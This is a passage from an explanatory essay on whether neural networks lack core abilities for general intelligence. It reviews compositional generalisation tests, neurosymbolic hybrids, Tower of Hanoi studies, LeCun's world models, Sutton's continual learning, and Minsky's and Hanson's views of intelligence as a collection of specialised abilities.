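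They tested 180 configurations of recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time and were the standard design for language before the transformer. In the easiest test, the networks trained on a random 80% of the commands and had to carry out the rest. The best network got 99.8% right. Training on only 4% of the commands still gave about 93% accuracy. However, the training set contained nearly all the pieces of each test command, so a network could succeed by recombining long stretches it had already seen.

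In another test, Lake and Baroni trained networks on every command that required up to 22 actions and tested them on commands that required 24 to 48. The best network got 20.8% of the test commands right. The networks might have been stopping too soon, so Lake and Baroni gave them the correct number of actions. The best score rose to 60.2%, but that network got only 23% of the 48-action commands right, compared with 96% of the 24-action commands.

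The test closest to Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument introduced a new verb. The network was trained on "jump" only by itself, but on "walk", "run" and "look" in every kind of command, and then had to carry out commands such as "jump twice". *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) reports an accuracy of 12.5% for recurrent networks where success required a systematic rule of this kind. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) attributes the failure to how networks represent words. Each word becomes a list of numbers, and the list for the new verb ended up unlike those for the other verbs, so the network could not treat it like them. But that can't be the whole explanation, because networks also failed on new combinations of familiar words, such as "jump around right".

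Bastings, Baroni and colleagues found in *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) that SCAN did not always measure the kind of generalisation it was meant to, and that networks which did well on it could do badly at translating actions back into commands. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) found that convolutional networks generalised better than recurrent ones, though their errors followed no pattern, which suggested they had not fully learned any of the rules.

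These results come from networks that predate large language models. In 2022, Google researchers reported that a language model scored at least 99% on every SCAN test after seeing 14 examples. But they had prompted it to split each command into parts and translate the parts in order, so they had given it much of the skill that SCAN was meant to test.

### Practice at generalising

Lake and Baroni, who created SCAN, changed the training instead of the architecture in a 2023 *Nature* paper. Their method was a form of meta-learning, which Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) describe in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* as giving a network practice at generalising. Ordinary training fits a network to one set of examples in the hope that it will handle new ones. Meta-learning presents many small learning problems, called episodes, each with its own examples and test questions.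 The weights change according to how well the network answers the questions, and they come to store a way of learning from examples.

In the 2023 experiment, every episode had a different invented language whose words stood for coloured circles. The network, a small transformer, might see that "dax" gives a red circle, "wif" a green one and "wif fep" three green ones, and then have to interpret "dax fep". The words would mean something else in the next episode, so memorising them didn't help. The network could only improve by getting better at working out meanings from examples and combining them.

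Twenty-five people who studied 14 examples from one such language interpreted about four fifths of the new instructions correctly, and the network did about as well. It also made similar mistakes, such as producing one circle for each word, but its training had deliberately included such mistakes, so the resemblance is weaker evidence. With similar practice on SCAN commands, the method got the new-verb test almost completely right. It still failed when the answers were longer or the sentences more complex than in its practice.

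So an ordinary network, trained by gradient descent, can handle new combinations systematically without a symbolic component. This is strong evidence against the claim that networks can't do it at all, but weaker evidence that they will do it without help, because people designed the episodes to teach exactly this skill. Griffiths and colleagues suggest an answer to this objection, which is that next-token prediction can itself be viewed as meta-learning. A web page often introduces a new term or pattern and then uses it, so predicting the rest rewards a model for learning from what it has just read. If that is enough to teach the skill, ordinary text would supply the episodes without anyone designing them.

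### Marcus's case for hybrids

Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks fail to learn rules that apply to every case. In one of his demonstrations, a simple network with one unit per digit is trained to copy binary numbers, but only even ones, which end in 0. Given an odd number, it copies every digit except the last, which it outputs as 0. This happens because gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the input that passes through it. The last input was always 0 in training, so the weights leading from it never changed, while the last output unit learned to give 0 every time. The rules "copy the number" and "copy it but end with 0" fit the training examples equally well. Most people would guess the first, but the network's inductive bias leads it to the second.

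In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), Marcus listed ten concerns, including the need for huge amounts of data, poor transfer to new situations and trouble telling causes from correlations. He didn't propose abandoning deep learning, but he thought reaching AGI would require other techniques as well. Eight years later, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he recommended a similar combination, with networks recognising patterns and classical methods helping with planning and reasoning. He described such hybrids as a starting point, not a panacea. By then he found Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code "genuinely impressive", though still too error-prone to trust.

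In between, Marcus claimed that the AI industry had adopted his approach without admitting it. Many leading models can call a code interpreter, software that runs programs the model has written. In a 2025 essay, he argued that OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 were therefore already hybrids, and that their better results with such tools vindicated him. Programs have variables and exact rules, so "hybrid" is a fair description of the combined system.

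A symbolic part that designers build in differs from one that a general model chooses to use. In a conventional hybrid, an engineer decides which problems go to the symbolic part and how to express them. With a code interpreter, the network decides whether a program would help, writes it and evaluates the result. The same interpreter is used for tax returns and molecules, and whatever the program contains about tax or chemistry came from the network. This kind of hybrid is therefore consistent with the claim that networks need no domain-specific solutions.

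Using an interpreter counts more against the claim that neural networks can manage alone. If a model fails without the interpreter, the interpreter supplies something the model lacks. This matters less for a long calculation, where the interpreter only does what pencil and paper do for a person. The gap would be more serious if a model needed a program for short problems that people solve in their heads.

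### The Tower of Hanoi

Marcus's favourite evidence on this point comes from the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks, the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest, then moves the others on top of it. Each added disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Three disks take 7 moves, ten take 1,023 and twenty take more than a million.

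In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Apple researchers used the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles because they could raise the difficulty without changing the rules. They asked models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to list every move, and a simulator checked the list. Ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models with few disks, but worse with somewhat more. By ten disks, accuracy was at or near zero for all of them. Near the point where they failed, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Including the solution method in the prompt didn't help.

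Critics answered that the models could not complete the longest puzzles within the output limit. Fifteen disks take 32,767 moves, or over 300,000 tokens at roughly ten tokens a move, and the limit was 64,000. A widely shared reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, added that models could write a short program to solve the same puzzle. Marcus dismisses this reply as an error-ridden joke written by an AI system. The limit does rule out a full answer for fifteen disks, but it can't explain the failures at ten, where the answer would need only about 10,000 tokens.

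A small chance of error on each move explains those failures better. If a model gets each move right with probability p, and errors are independent, it completes the 2ⁿ − 1 moves needed for n disks with probability p raised to that power. With p at 99.9%, it would solve seven disks 88% of the time, ten disks 36% and twelve disks less than 2%. This looks like a sudden loss of ability, though the model is just as accurate at each step. It would also explain why giving the models the method didn't help, since the difficulty was in carrying it out. It does not explain Apple's most interesting finding, that the models wrote less as the puzzles got harder.

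Later in 2025, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, by Meyerson and colleagues at Cognizant AI Lab, reported that a small OpenAI language model had solved the puzzle with twenty disks, making all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. Each call to the model produced one move, and the system chose each move by a vote among repeated calls. So language models can carry out a very long procedure without a symbolic planner. But people wrote the program that divided up the task and included a rule for choosing the next move in the prompt, so the solution depended on a harness made for this puzzle.

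### What the hybrid robot was given

*The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Tufts University, extended the comparison to robots, and Marcus cited it as further support for hybrids. The researchers had a simulated robot arm play the Tower of Hanoi with blocks on three platforms. They compared a hybrid system with π0, a neural network that turns camera images and instructions directly into movements. One version of π0 received only the command "Play Towers of Hanoi", while the other received the correct moves one by one, as instructions in English.

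| Success rate | Hybrid | π0 alone | π0 with a correct plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move | 99% | 87% | 59.6% |
| Three blocks | 95% | 34% | 0% |
| Four blocks (not seen in training) | 78% | 0% | 0% |

Marcus reads this as another case where neural networks solve small versions of a puzzle and fail on larger ones. But π0 failed two thirds of the time even on the small version, and Duggan and colleagues report that these were mainly failures of movement, such as not reaching a block accurately. The success rates on single moves support this explanation. A robot that succeeds at 87% of single moves should complete seven in a row about 38% of the time, close to the actual 34%. The same calculation for the hybrid gives 93%, against an actual 95%. The moves were not really independent, since many of π0's failures came early in the game. Still, the hybrid's advantage on three blocks seems to come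 mostly from better motor control and little from better planning.

The version of π0 with a correct plan makes this clearer still, because it never completed a game even though it had the one thing a symbolic planner could offer. The four-block result is more favourable to Marcus. Both versions of π0 tended to repeat the movements for three blocks, so they had learned a routine, whereas the hybrid could work out a new plan.

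The hybrid owed much of its success to what people gave it. Its planner was an existing hand-written program, but a general one, able to search for a plan in any domain that someone describes in a standard format. A separate rule solver inferred the description of this domain, including which moves were possible and what they did, from 50 demonstrations of stacking, none of which showed a complete game. People had labelled the steps in those demonstrations, and the training data included links showing which stackings could follow which. Neural networks produced the movements, and a filter gave the networks only the positions of the blocks relevant to each step. π0 had 300 demonstrations, including full solutions, but none of these labels or links.

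So the planner was not domain-specific, but some of the preparation was. Marcus acknowledges that the system is purpose-built and says he would prefer a general one that could work out what each occasion required. The hybrid trained in 34 minutes and used 0.85 megajoules, while each version of π0 took more than a day and a half and used about 65 to 70 megajoules. That is a large saving for one task, but π0 was already a general-purpose robot model, and the comparison leaves out the work of preparing labels for each new task.

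Duggan and colleagues also explained the rules to OpenAI's GPT-5 and asked it to plan from pictures of the blocks. Of its 50 plans, 84% were optimal and the rest were invalid. Two much smaller models produced no valid plans. GPT-5 could therefore read the scene and find the shortest solution most of the time, with nothing built for the purpose. Because it dates from 2025, its score is weak evidence of the limits of the models available by late 2026.

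Other systems combine the two approaches with less preparation. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026), a model that handles images and text gathers the facts relevant to a household task and writes them as a formal problem, which a search program then solves. This succeeded in 94.5–99.5% of tasks in one simulated home environment and 90.3–97.8% in another. Small models with the search program were more reliable than much larger models without it. *Toward Accurate Long-Horizon Robotic Manipulation* (2025) describes a robot that completed the Tower of Hanoi in several trials, using general-purpose models and a scene graph, which is an explicit record of the objects present and their relations. These systems support Marcus better than the Tufts robot does, because the network formulates the problem itself. The symbolic part still needs an explicit account of what each action does, which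 is much easier to write for a simulated kitchen than for a company or a laboratory.

### Symbols in the training data

In 2025, Griffiths and colleagues, including Lake, who had co-written the SCAN paper, revisited Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument and concluded that modern networks now show the behaviour that once seemed to require symbols. Language models can combine ideas that are unlikely to have appeared together in training, for instance by writing a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many prime numbers. They also produce syntactic structures that are absent from their training data, as GPT-2, a model from 2019, did in about two thirds of the sentences it generated.

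The remaining test is learning from few examples, which depends on inductive bias. People often favour rules that are easy to express in programs or logic, and psychologists took this as evidence that people think in symbols. Meta-learning can give neural networks similar preferences.

Griffiths and colleagues conclude that if a network without built-in symbols can behave this way, the same behaviour in people no longer proves that people have built-in symbols. They don't claim that networks match human thinking. A misspelling or a change in capital letters can still alter a language model's answer unexpectedly. Language models also learn from trillions of words, while a person needs perhaps 10 to 100 million, and networks trained on amounts closer to a child's experience are much less capable.

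They add a caveat, more important for AI, that networks have shown these abilities only after training on data that symbolic systems produced, such as language, computer code and mathematics. Reasoning models also depend on symbolic programs to check their answers. The training data may therefore already provide part of what Marcus wants from symbols built into the machine. This would still allow a purely neural system to reach general intelligence, but only in a world where people have already written down a great deal in symbols.

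People have this help too, since children grow up surrounded by language and learn arithmetic at school. But people also invented language and arithmetic, so human brains can create symbol systems as well as absorb them. Griffiths and colleagues leave open whether a network could develop the same abilities by a route closer to a child's. Researchers have trained networks on first-person video instead of huge collections of text, and so far those networks lack strong symbolic abilities. But they have had far less experience than a child, and they cannot act on what they see.

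## The view that neural networks still lack solutions to core problems

Yann LeCun, Rich Sutton and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen think that today's methods lack a general solution to at least one core problem, and that neither larger language models nor a separate fix for each field would provide one. They disagree about what is missing.

### LeCun's six modules

LeCun thinks an intelligent system has to predict the consequences of its actions before it acts, and that text alone can't teach it to do this. He doesn't count stored knowledge as intelligence. In 2026 he paraphrased the psychologist Jean Piaget as saying that intelligence is "what you do when you don't know", according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*.

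LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes a design for such a system, and Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes its six modules. Suppose the system is driving towards a bend on a snowy road. The configurator adjusts the other modules to the task, for instance by making perception pick out ice and ignore shop signs. The perception module estimates the car's speed, the shape of the bend and the state of the surface. The actor proposes sequences of steering and braking, and the world model predicts where the car would end up after each one. The cost module rates how bad each predicted outcome would be as a single number, its cost. A short-term memory stores the current and predicted states and their costs. The actor then carries out the first action of the lowest-cost sequence, and the cycle starts again.

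The cost module has two parts. Designers fix the intrinsic cost, which measures immediate harm such as damage to the car. The critic is a network that learns to predict future intrinsic costs. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* says that every module except the actor and the intrinsic cost is a deep neural network trained by gradient descent. The design is therefore mostly neural, and its division into modules is not specific to any domain. Domain knowledge could still enter through the cost module, because LeCun wanted it to include costs specific to the task. Somebody would have to define a bad outcome for each task, much as people have to write the automatic checks for today's reasoning models.

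Meta AI acknowledged in 2022 that researchers still had to work out how to train the design's critic and configurator and how to use its memory. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) cites a review that calls the configurator underspecified, and adds that the system has no lasting store of facts. The system would have to keep each fact either in its weights, where changing the fact requires retraining, or in short-term memory, where the fact is lost when the memory is cleared.

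### Predicting descriptions instead of pixels

LeCun wants the world model to learn mostly by watching video, since the next moment of a video shows whether a prediction was right, just as the next word of a text does. But predicting video pixel by pixel works badly. Suppose the car in front turns left (−1) half the time and right (1) half the time. A network that minimises its squared error will predict the average, 0, which means the car goes straight on, although it never does. In an image, the average of several possible futures is a blur. Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, explain that language models avoid the problem because they can give a probability to every word in a dictionary, whereas nobody can list every possible video frame.

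LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). One encoder network turns what the system has seen, x, into a list of numbers s(x), called a representation. Another turns what comes next, y, into a list s(y). A predictor network P then tries to work out the second list from the first. The prediction loss is

L = ‖P(s(x), z) − s(y)‖²

which is the squared distance between the predicted list and the actual one. The extra input z stands for whatever x leaves open, such as which way the car will turn. Training has to limit the information in z, or the predictor could simply read the answer from it. Because the encoders learn too, they can drop details that are impossible to predict, like the position of each leaf on a roadside tree.

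If the encoders produce the same list for every input, say all zeros, this loss is zero because the predictor is always right, but the representation contains no information. Researchers call this collapse. One remedy, VICReg, adds a penalty of max(0, 1 − σ) for each number in the list, where σ is that number's standard deviation across a batch of examples. A collapsed encoder has σ = 0 for every number, so each penalty is at its maximum of 1. A second penalty discourages the numbers from varying together, so that they don't all encode the same fact.

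*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-authored, uses a newer remedy called SIGReg. It pushes the lists towards a bell-shaped distribution that is equally wide in every direction. The program checks this by projecting the lists onto 1,024 random directions and measuring how far each projection departs from a bell curve. *A Lightweight Library for Energy-Based Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) compared SIGReg with VICReg on a standard set of small images and found that they reached similar peak performance, but VICReg needed more careful tuning.

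### What V-JEPA 2 could do with a robot

The largest test of the idea on robots so far comes from Meta. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder with up to a billion weights on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid patches of each clip and had the network predict the representations of the hidden parts. To prevent collapse, they took the target representations from a second copy of the encoder. This copy's weights were a running average of the first's, so gradient descent couldn't directly make the targets easier.

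They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, with records of the arm's position. The predictor learned how the representation of the scene changes when the arm moves. A person gives the robot a picture of the goal, and the program samples hundreds of possible movements, predicts the result of each and compares that prediction with the representation of the goal picture. It then samples again around the best candidates. After several rounds, the robot makes the chosen movement and plans again.

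Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a network that learns to imitate demonstrations. Each figure is an average over ten trials in each laboratory.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
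| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

The figures are rough, since the robot's success rate was far higher for placing the box than for grasping it, which it must do first. Still, V-JEPA 2's advantage over Octo is large on most tasks. A comparison with Cosmos, a video generator from Nvidia, supports LeCun's case against predicting images in detail. When the robot planned with Cosmos, it took four minutes per action and never succeeded in placing an object. With V-JEPA 2, it took 16 seconds per action, although it considered ten times as many candidate actions.

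For the pick-and-place tasks, however, people gave the robot three pictures, one of the object in the gripper, one of it near its destination and one of it in place, and decided in advance how many steps to spend on each. Dividing a task into stages is the hierarchical planning that LeCun lists as an unsolved problem, so here people did this for the robot. Assran and colleagues say longer plans are difficult because prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially. They also had to try several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked.

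LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs to continue this work. The company raised $1.03 billion before it had published any research of its own, according to LeMagIT's *Modèles monde*. LeCun and several people who later joined the company had published VL-JEPA, a model for images and text with 1.6 billion weights, in December 2025. It reportedly matched the best models of about 2 billion weights at understanding images, with 2.85 times fewer decoding operations. In September 2026, an AMI Labs vice-president said the company was still in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

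LeWorldModel, from March 2026, is a better guide to recent progress, though LeCun signed it as a New York University professor and not for the company. The model has only 15 million weights and trains in a few hours on a single graphics chip. Maes and colleagues report that it plans up to 48 times faster than world models built on large pretrained networks. In a simulated task of pushing a block into position, its success rate was 18% higher than the closest earlier method's. LeWorldModel's approach makes JEPAs easier to train and with less computing power, but the tasks are still short and the system still needs a picture of the goal.

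### Sutton's objection to imitation

In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton objected that language models learn to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen. For example, a model can explain how to fix a leaking tap because pretraining taught it what people write about taps. But it gets no feedback on whether the leak stopped, and its weights stay the same either way. Sutton also denied that predicting the next token is a real goal, because it doesn't aim to change anything outside the model. Without such a goal, he said, there is no standard for judging one action better than another.

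This applies fully to pretraining but less well to reasoning models. If a model writes a program that fails its tests, and training then makes it less likely to write that program again, it has learned from a consequence. Patel suggested in the interview that imitation could give a model a useful starting point for learning from experience, and reasoning models are trained in roughly this order. AlphaGo was too, although AlphaGo Zero later did better without imitation.

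Sutton's stronger point is that models stop learning when training ends. Developers then freeze the weights, as Transformer notes, and use the same ones for every customer. A model can read notes from earlier sessions, which helps with facts and instructions but less with skills that are hard to put into words. The medical rules of the 1970s had the same limitation. Sutton wants continual learning, in which an agent keeps updating itself from experience for as long as it runs.

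Developers can't simply keep training a network on new data, because of catastrophic forgetting, in which the network loses old abilities as it learns new ones. A unit with two weights shows how this happens. Let its output be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, start both weights at 0, and train it to output 2 for the input (1, 1). Gradient descent raises both weights to 1. Now train it to output 0 for the input (1, 0). Only w₁ affects this output, so w₁ falls to 0 and w₂ stays at 1. The unit now outputs 1 for the first example instead of 2. Alternating between the examples would have led to weights of 0 and 2, which fit both. For the same reason, developers often mix old training data with the new. An agent that learned this way for years would have to store and retrain on more and more old data.

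Another approach is to change fewer weights. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin and colleagues used a language model with a large bank of memory slots, only a few of which are active for each token. To teach the model new facts, they updated only the slots it used heavily for those facts and rarely for ordinary text. Its score on a test of general questions fell by 11%, compared with 89% after ordinary training on the same facts and 71% after a common method that trains a small set of added weights. The model learned the new facts equally well with all three methods.

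That is a large improvement for isolated facts, but Sutton wants an agent that acquires skills and goals from its own actions, which is much harder to test. People who build language models partly agree with him. According to The Decoder, Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, said in 2026 that reasoning keeps getting more general but that models still lack the ability to learn from experience.

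### Benson-Tilsen's missing ideas

Benson-Tilsen doubts that continual learning would be enough. His essay *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, written before his debate with Demski, lists it with memory, self-play and learning over long periods among the things people name when they say "we just need X". He objects that the first working version of an idea is rarely the most powerful. AlphaZero used self-play, for example, but playing a board game against a copy of oneself is much less rich than children's play or the competition between evolving species. He expects that a continually trained language model would still be slow to form new concepts and adapt old ones.

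Tsvi Benson-Tilsen thinks a strong mind needs many algorithmic ideas. These are on the level of gradient descent, search and probability distributions, not facts about particular subjects. Evolution found such ideas by varying the designs of brains in many ways over an immense time, with feedback on how good a mind each design grew into after years of sensing and acting. People have found few of them and, in his opinion, not very impressive ones. A computer doesn't contain the rest by default, just as a pile of steel isn't a bridge. He concludes that without strong evidence that we already have most of the ideas, we should spread our guesses about when AGI will arrive over a long period. In the earlier essay, his median was around 2075.

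Benson-Tilsen considers the performance of language models weak evidence that neural networks have solved the core problems. When a model does something we thought required general intelligence, we may raise our estimate of the model's intelligence, but we should also lower our estimate of how much intelligence the task requires. He thinks most people do only the first. If a person talks fluently about category theory, we can assume that they would recognise the same structures in an unfamiliar setting. We can't assume this of a language model, he says, because training has optimised it for tasks that are short, easy to score and well covered by data.

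Benson-Tilsen also distinguishes between copying an idea and originating it. A child works out the concept of a chair mostly alone, by seeing and sitting on chairs, and learns the word later, while a language model gets the concept from people who already have it. An idea doesn't have to be new to the world to count as original in this sense, so someone who reinvents long division has originated it. He considers the ability to originate ideas the real test of whether AGI is close.

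Demski answered that models do originate ideas a little, citing the experiment in which a language model inferred the code of an unnamed function from its inputs and outputs. Benson-Tilsen replied that the model had only attached a name to elements it already contained. This reply makes his position hard to test, because almost any discovery combines elements that the discoverer already had. AlphaZero is a better counterexample, because it rediscovered standard chess openings by playing against itself, which counts as originating ideas by his definition. But it did so only inside a small world with exact rules, and Benson-Tilsen would say that a mind needs a much more general version of the ability.

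Benson-Tilsen's argument also doesn't say what the missing ideas are or whether they would be neural. That is reasonable if nobody has had them yet, as he thinks, but it means that no particular success can refute him, because he can always say that the task needed less intelligence than it seemed to. Original mathematics by AI systems would make this reply harder to defend than good exam results do. He does accept that language models should somewhat shorten our estimates of how long general intelligence will take, and that we might already have enough ideas.

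### Four lists that hardly agree

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Lake, Ullman, Tenenbaum and Gershman drew on cognitive science to identify what neural networks lack. They argued that people learn quickly because they build models of cause and effect, and do not just find patterns. Children also understand early on how objects move and what other people want. The paper left open whether this understanding is innate or learned in infancy.

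The table shows their list beside the others. LeCun's list comes from the three challenges that Dawid and LeCun describe. AMI Labs has since added persistent memory to its aims, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*.

| | What is missing | Where it should come from |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Models that predict the effects of actions; reasoning compatible with deep learning; planning at several levels of detail; persistent memory | Mostly watching, with some action |
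| Sutton | Goals in the world; continual learning from consequences | Trial and error throughout the agent's life |
| Benson-Tilsen | Several unknown algorithmic ideas; the ability to originate concepts | Fundamental research on intelligence |
| Lake and colleagues | Intuitive physics and psychology; causal models built from reusable parts; learning to learn | Early knowledge, innate or learned, and practice on related tasks |

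A model of how the world responds to actions comes closest to appearing on every list, but the proposed methods for learning one conflict. LeCun has compared learning by prediction to a cake and reinforcement learning to the cherry on top, because a reward carries only a few bits of information. Sutton treats rewards and consequences as central. He also wouldn't build in early knowledge of objects and people, which Lake and colleagues would allow to be innate. Only one list includes understanding other minds, and Benson-Tilsen would distrust any list presented as complete.

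Neural networks may well lack something, but experts disagree about what it is, so we shouldn't trust any one answer very much. We have little reason to think that solving LeCun's problem, or Sutton's, would be the last step. Some of the problems experts name may also need no new idea. Lake later showed that an ordinary transformer could learn to combine familiar parts in new ways, and get better at learning, when it had enough practice at both.

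### How much experience learning takes

These critics all point out that people learn from much less data than neural networks do. Lake and colleagues used the example of the Atari game Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo while jumping between ice floes. DeepMind's 2015 game-playing network trained on about 924 hours of play, nearly 500 times as much as the human player it was compared with, but performed less than a tenth as well. The gap then narrowed quickly, and in 2021 EfficientZero, a successor to MuZero, had a median score slightly above the human level on 26 Atari games after two hours of play on each. The improvement came from better use of the learned model, not from knowledge about particular games.

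The most quoted comparison is with learning to drive. The 50 supervised hours that Florida requires would cover about 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour, and Waymo's cars have driven 200 million miles, over 130,000 times as far. But they didn't need all those miles to learn to drive. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service in Phoenix in 2020 after roughly a tenth of that distance, which reduces the ratio to about 13,000, not counting simulated miles. The standards also differ. New drivers have to pass a test, and teenagers who have just passed it crash far more often than experienced adults, while Waymo has to show that serious accidents are extremely rare.

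A more basic reply is that the teenager's training began long before the first lesson, through hundreds of millions of years of evolution. This is true, but the human genome is too small to hold anything like the weights of a trained network. It has about 3 billion letters at two bits each, or 750 megabytes, and only part of it concerns the brain. A language model with 100 billion weights typically takes up about 200 gigabytes. Evolution must have passed on something much more compact, such as rules for wiring a brain and for learning from experience. That fits Benson-Tilsen's picture of a few powerful ideas better than it fits the comparison of evolution to pretraining.

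A teenager learning to drive also draws on sixteen years of earlier experience, or about 82,000 hours at 14 waking hours a day. V-JEPA 2 learned from more than a million hours of video, about twelve times as much, and could not reliably pick up a box. The hours aren't equivalent, because the teenager chose where to look and could touch things, but LeCun's approach has not yet closed the efficiency gap he criticises in others.

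The BabyLM Challenge is a more controlled test for language. Since 2023 it has invited researchers to train models on at most 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear by adolescence. Demski told Benson-Tilsen that this research had changed his mind, because small changes to the transformer and repeated passes over the text had produced models about as good as GPT-2, which had learned from several billion words. Benson-Tilsen answered that these models were still far worse than current ones.

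Scores from the 2024 round suggest that both were partly right. The winner, GPT-BERT, learned both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones. It chose the grammatical sentence from a pair 86% of the time, compared with about 82% for GPT-2 and 89% for people. On a test of basic knowledge about the world, such as where objects are and how they behave, it scored only 58%, where guessing would give 50%. The version trained on 10 million words scored 81% on grammar and 55% on world knowledge.

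So a neural network can learn most of the grammar these tests cover from as many words as a child hears, without built-in grammatical rules. It did need many more passes over the text than a child gets, and the organisers of the 2025 round limited entrants to ten. LeCun would predict the weakness in world knowledge, but the comparison puts the network at a disadvantage here, since a child learns where objects are and how they behave mostly by seeing and handling them.

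## The view that intelligence is a collection of specialised abilities

LeCun, Sutton and Benson-Tilsen all want general solutions to problems such as planning or lifelong learning. Other thinkers doubt that intelligence has a general core. They see it as a large collection of abilities that each suit one kind of task, so they think building a mind means building many domain-specific solutions and getting them to work together.

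### Minsky's society of agents

Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, gave this view its best-known form in his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*. He described the mind as many simple agents, none intelligent alone, grouped into larger agencies. In *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* (1990), Minsky applied the idea to the dispute between neural networks and symbolic AI. He thought both camps were wrong to imitate physics by trying to explain everything with a few principles. He preferred biology as a model because he took the brain to contain "thousands of different, specialized sub-systems".

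His main argument is that no single way of representing knowledge suits every goal, because each makes some things look alike and others different. To solve a new problem, a system has to work out which of its past problems resemble it, and resemblance depends on the goal. For example, if two armchairs have the same shape but one is much heavier, they are alike to someone who wants to sit down but not to someone who has to carry one upstairs.

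Minsky gave an example from logic, with four statements A, B, C and D. One formula is "A or B or C or D". A second joins all six possible pairs with "or", starting with "A and B, or A and C", and a third does the same with the four possible groups of three. The formulas mean "at least one is true", "at least two are true" and "at least three are true", which are obviously related. But they have little in common when written out, so a program that compared them only symbol by symbol would miss the connection.

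He therefore wanted a mind to hold several representations at once. On his account, hearing "Mary gave Jack the book" makes a person picture the scene, recall how handing something over feels, expect the usual steps of giving and guess at Mary's motives. If one line of thought gets stuck, another can take over.

The specialists also need managers. Each specialist develops its own internal language, so the others can't follow its workings, and they all compete for limited resources. Minsky thought managers would have to work from summaries of what the specialists do, because the details would overwhelm them. He guessed that people have a long-range planner, a supervisor that reasons partly in language and a censor that remembers past failures. (How far such parts can develop separately is a further question.)

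Minsky considered whether "one single, huge net" could learn everything by itself. He accepted that this was possible in principle, since evolution had produced human brains through one enormous search, but he thought it was unrealistic because that search had taken a billion years and countless lives. He expected designers to assemble minds from ready-made learning modules, deciding what each module should learn and which other modules should reward it.

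So far, engineers have had more success with the huge net. Minsky wrote that giving a trained network a different job would generally require changing all its weights, yet a language model can translate a letter and then debug a program with the same weights. He also expected uniform networks to fail beyond a certain size, though he admitted that this size might be large enough for any practical purpose. However, today's networks are less uniform than those he criticised. He complained that networks lacked short-term memory, but a transformer can use everything in its current text. Many large models also send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. This is a little like a society of specialists, except that each sub-network learns its role during training.

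### Hanson's case for content

The economist Robin Hanson defended a related view in late 2008, in a debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on the blog Overcoming Bias. According to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, they mainly discussed whether an AI system might suddenly improve itself far beyond human control. If intelligence depends on a few deep insights, a system that found them might improve very quickly. Hanson thought intelligence depended mostly on accumulated content, which takes time to gather.

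Hanson was sympathetic to the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, whose program EURISKO had searched for new rules of thumb in the early 1980s. In a passage quoted in a comment on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, Hanson reported Lenat's conclusion from this work that "architecture is overrated" and that AI systems learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. Lenat then started Cyc, a project in which people entered common-sense knowledge by hand. The plan was to continue until the system knew enough to read and ask questions for itself. The commenter thought Hanson's view implied that deep learning couldn't work, since each skill would need its own engineering.

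Hanson was wrong about how machines would acquire intelligence. He expected programs that could use Cyc to arrive well before programs that could use ordinary human writing, but the reverse happened. His claim that content matters to intelligence has held up fairly well. A transformer with random weights has the same architecture as a finished language model but can do nothing useful. Lenat's idea that knowledge speeds up learning also fits the way language models can pick up a new task from a few examples, though only after being trained on an enormous amount of text.

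In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson compared intelligence to a set of tools that are not fully general. He argued that most of the value in tools comes from the more specific ones, and he saw no reason for intelligence to be different. He added that academic subjects often reduce to a few simple essences, while living things and industries improve through many small changes. Computers only partly fit the comparison with tools, because a single general-purpose machine replaced the typewriter, the filing cabinet and the drawing board, but people had to write separate software for each job.

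### Drexler's expanding services

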